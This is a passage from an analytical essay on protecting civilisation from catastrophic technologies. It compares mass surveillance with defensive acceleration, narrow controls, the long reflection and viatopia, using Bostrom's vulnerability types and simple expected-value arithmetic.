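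The Ye Wenjie effect could create a vicious circle. Surveillance might slowly turn a society totalitarian, which would radicalise more people and so seem to justify more surveillance. Suppose that a system stops 90 per cent of 8,000 attackers but also doubles their number. It then leaves 1,600 attackers instead of 800, which is still far fewer than 8,000. The number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. If the system stops only 30 per cent of attackers, an increase of 43 per cent is enough. The vicious circle is therefore a more serious objection to a weak system than to an effective one.

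People can develop such hatred without totalitarianism, even in the novel that inspired Ćirković. Ye Wenjie's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the clearest real case, developed in democratic Japan. Ćirković could answer that he counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, and that Aum had such an ideology. But that makes the effect harder to test, because almost any group that wants to destroy the world could then count as totalitarian.

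### Less drastic protection

Several proposals aim to make civilisation safer without watching everyone. The best known is "d/acc", from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He set it out in an essay, "My techno-optimism", in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The approach resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but gives strong preference to defences that leave people free and do not put a central authority in charge. It covers physical and biological defences, computer security, and ways to identify misinformation.

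Narrow controls, such as restrictions on DNA synthesis, limit access to a few dangerous materials or tools. The long reflection and MacAskill's viatopia are more like conditions in which a civilisation could choose its future well than like defences. The table compares how far each would deal with Bostrom's four types of vulnerability.

| | Accidents (Type-0) | Easy destruction (Type-1) | Incentives for the powerful (Type-2a) | Incentives for everyone (Type-2b) |
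|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defensive acceleration** | Little help | Good where a defence exists | Could help or harm | Helps if it produces cheap, clean substitutes |
| **Narrow controls** | Cover only experiments that already look risky | Cover only known materials and methods | Weak, because states can exempt themselves | Good if a few firms make the harmful product |
| **Long reflection** | Could postpone risky experiments | Needs another solution first | Needs another solution first | Needs another solution first |
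| **Viatopia** | Needs a way to notice the danger | Needs another solution first | Needs another solution first | Needs another solution first |

Defensive acceleration is most promising in biology, because measures such as masks and clean air can block infection. Between states, however, a defence can be destabilising. A country with a shield that stopped nearly every missile could strike first without fearing retaliation, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. A lasting advantage for defence could also make the first division of the stars permanent.

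Tabarrok goes further than Buterin and argues that fast, broad progress makes it more likely that an antidote will arrive in time. The effect of breadth may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and civilisation survives if the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance of survival is 50 per cent. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of survival only to about 55 per cent. A critic of his essay also pointed out that an antidote has to be used as well as discovered. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach people everywhere.

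The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows that narrow controls can solve a Type-2b problem when regulators know which product to restrict. Such controls would be nearly useless against the easy bomb, whose ingredients are in every home.

The long reflection would give people time to find a narrow target, but they would have to survive that long. With a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of completing a thousand-year reflection is only 37 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord therefore places the long reflection after humanity has reached "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The reflection would also need protection against anyone who used the delay to seize power or settle the galaxy first. Similarly, a viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, must already have some way to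 stop plotters and prevent wars, but the idea does not supply one.

These routes still change the trade-off, because a surveillance system has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. Suppose that defensive technology and narrow controls together raise the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.88 without making the surviving future any worse. The expected value is then 0.088. A surveillance system that raises the chance of survival to 0.95 is now worth choosing only if it keeps the value of a surviving future above 0.093, which means it can destroy only 7 per cent of that value, rather than 16. But if masks, vaccines and controls are useless against a new pathogen, the limit returns to 16 per cent.

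Another compromise is to monitor only certain activities and stop when the danger has passed. Its value depends on whether people can end the monitoring before permanent control becomes possible. Suppose that most of the danger comes in the first decade, and that people have an even chance of dismantling the system each decade. If tools for permanent control arrive after thirty years, the system has a 12.5 per cent chance of still being there. Even if every future in which it remains is worthless, the expected value is 0.95 × 0.0875 = 0.083, slightly better than doing nothing. If the tools arrive after twenty years, the chance is 25 per cent and the expected value falls to 0.071. Cremer and Kemp's evidence that temporary emergency measures tend to become permanent is a reason to doubt the assumed even chance per decade.

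All these measures need some agreement before a disaster, which is harder to get than the quick agreement that follows one. Cremer and Kemp offer a hopeful precedent. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have discouraged further research on them. Governments acted before any climatic catastrophe and without monitoring ordinary people. But they may have had little to lose, since nobody had shown that changing the weather could win a war. A technology that promised a decisive victory, or one that anybody could use at home, would be much harder to restrict this way.
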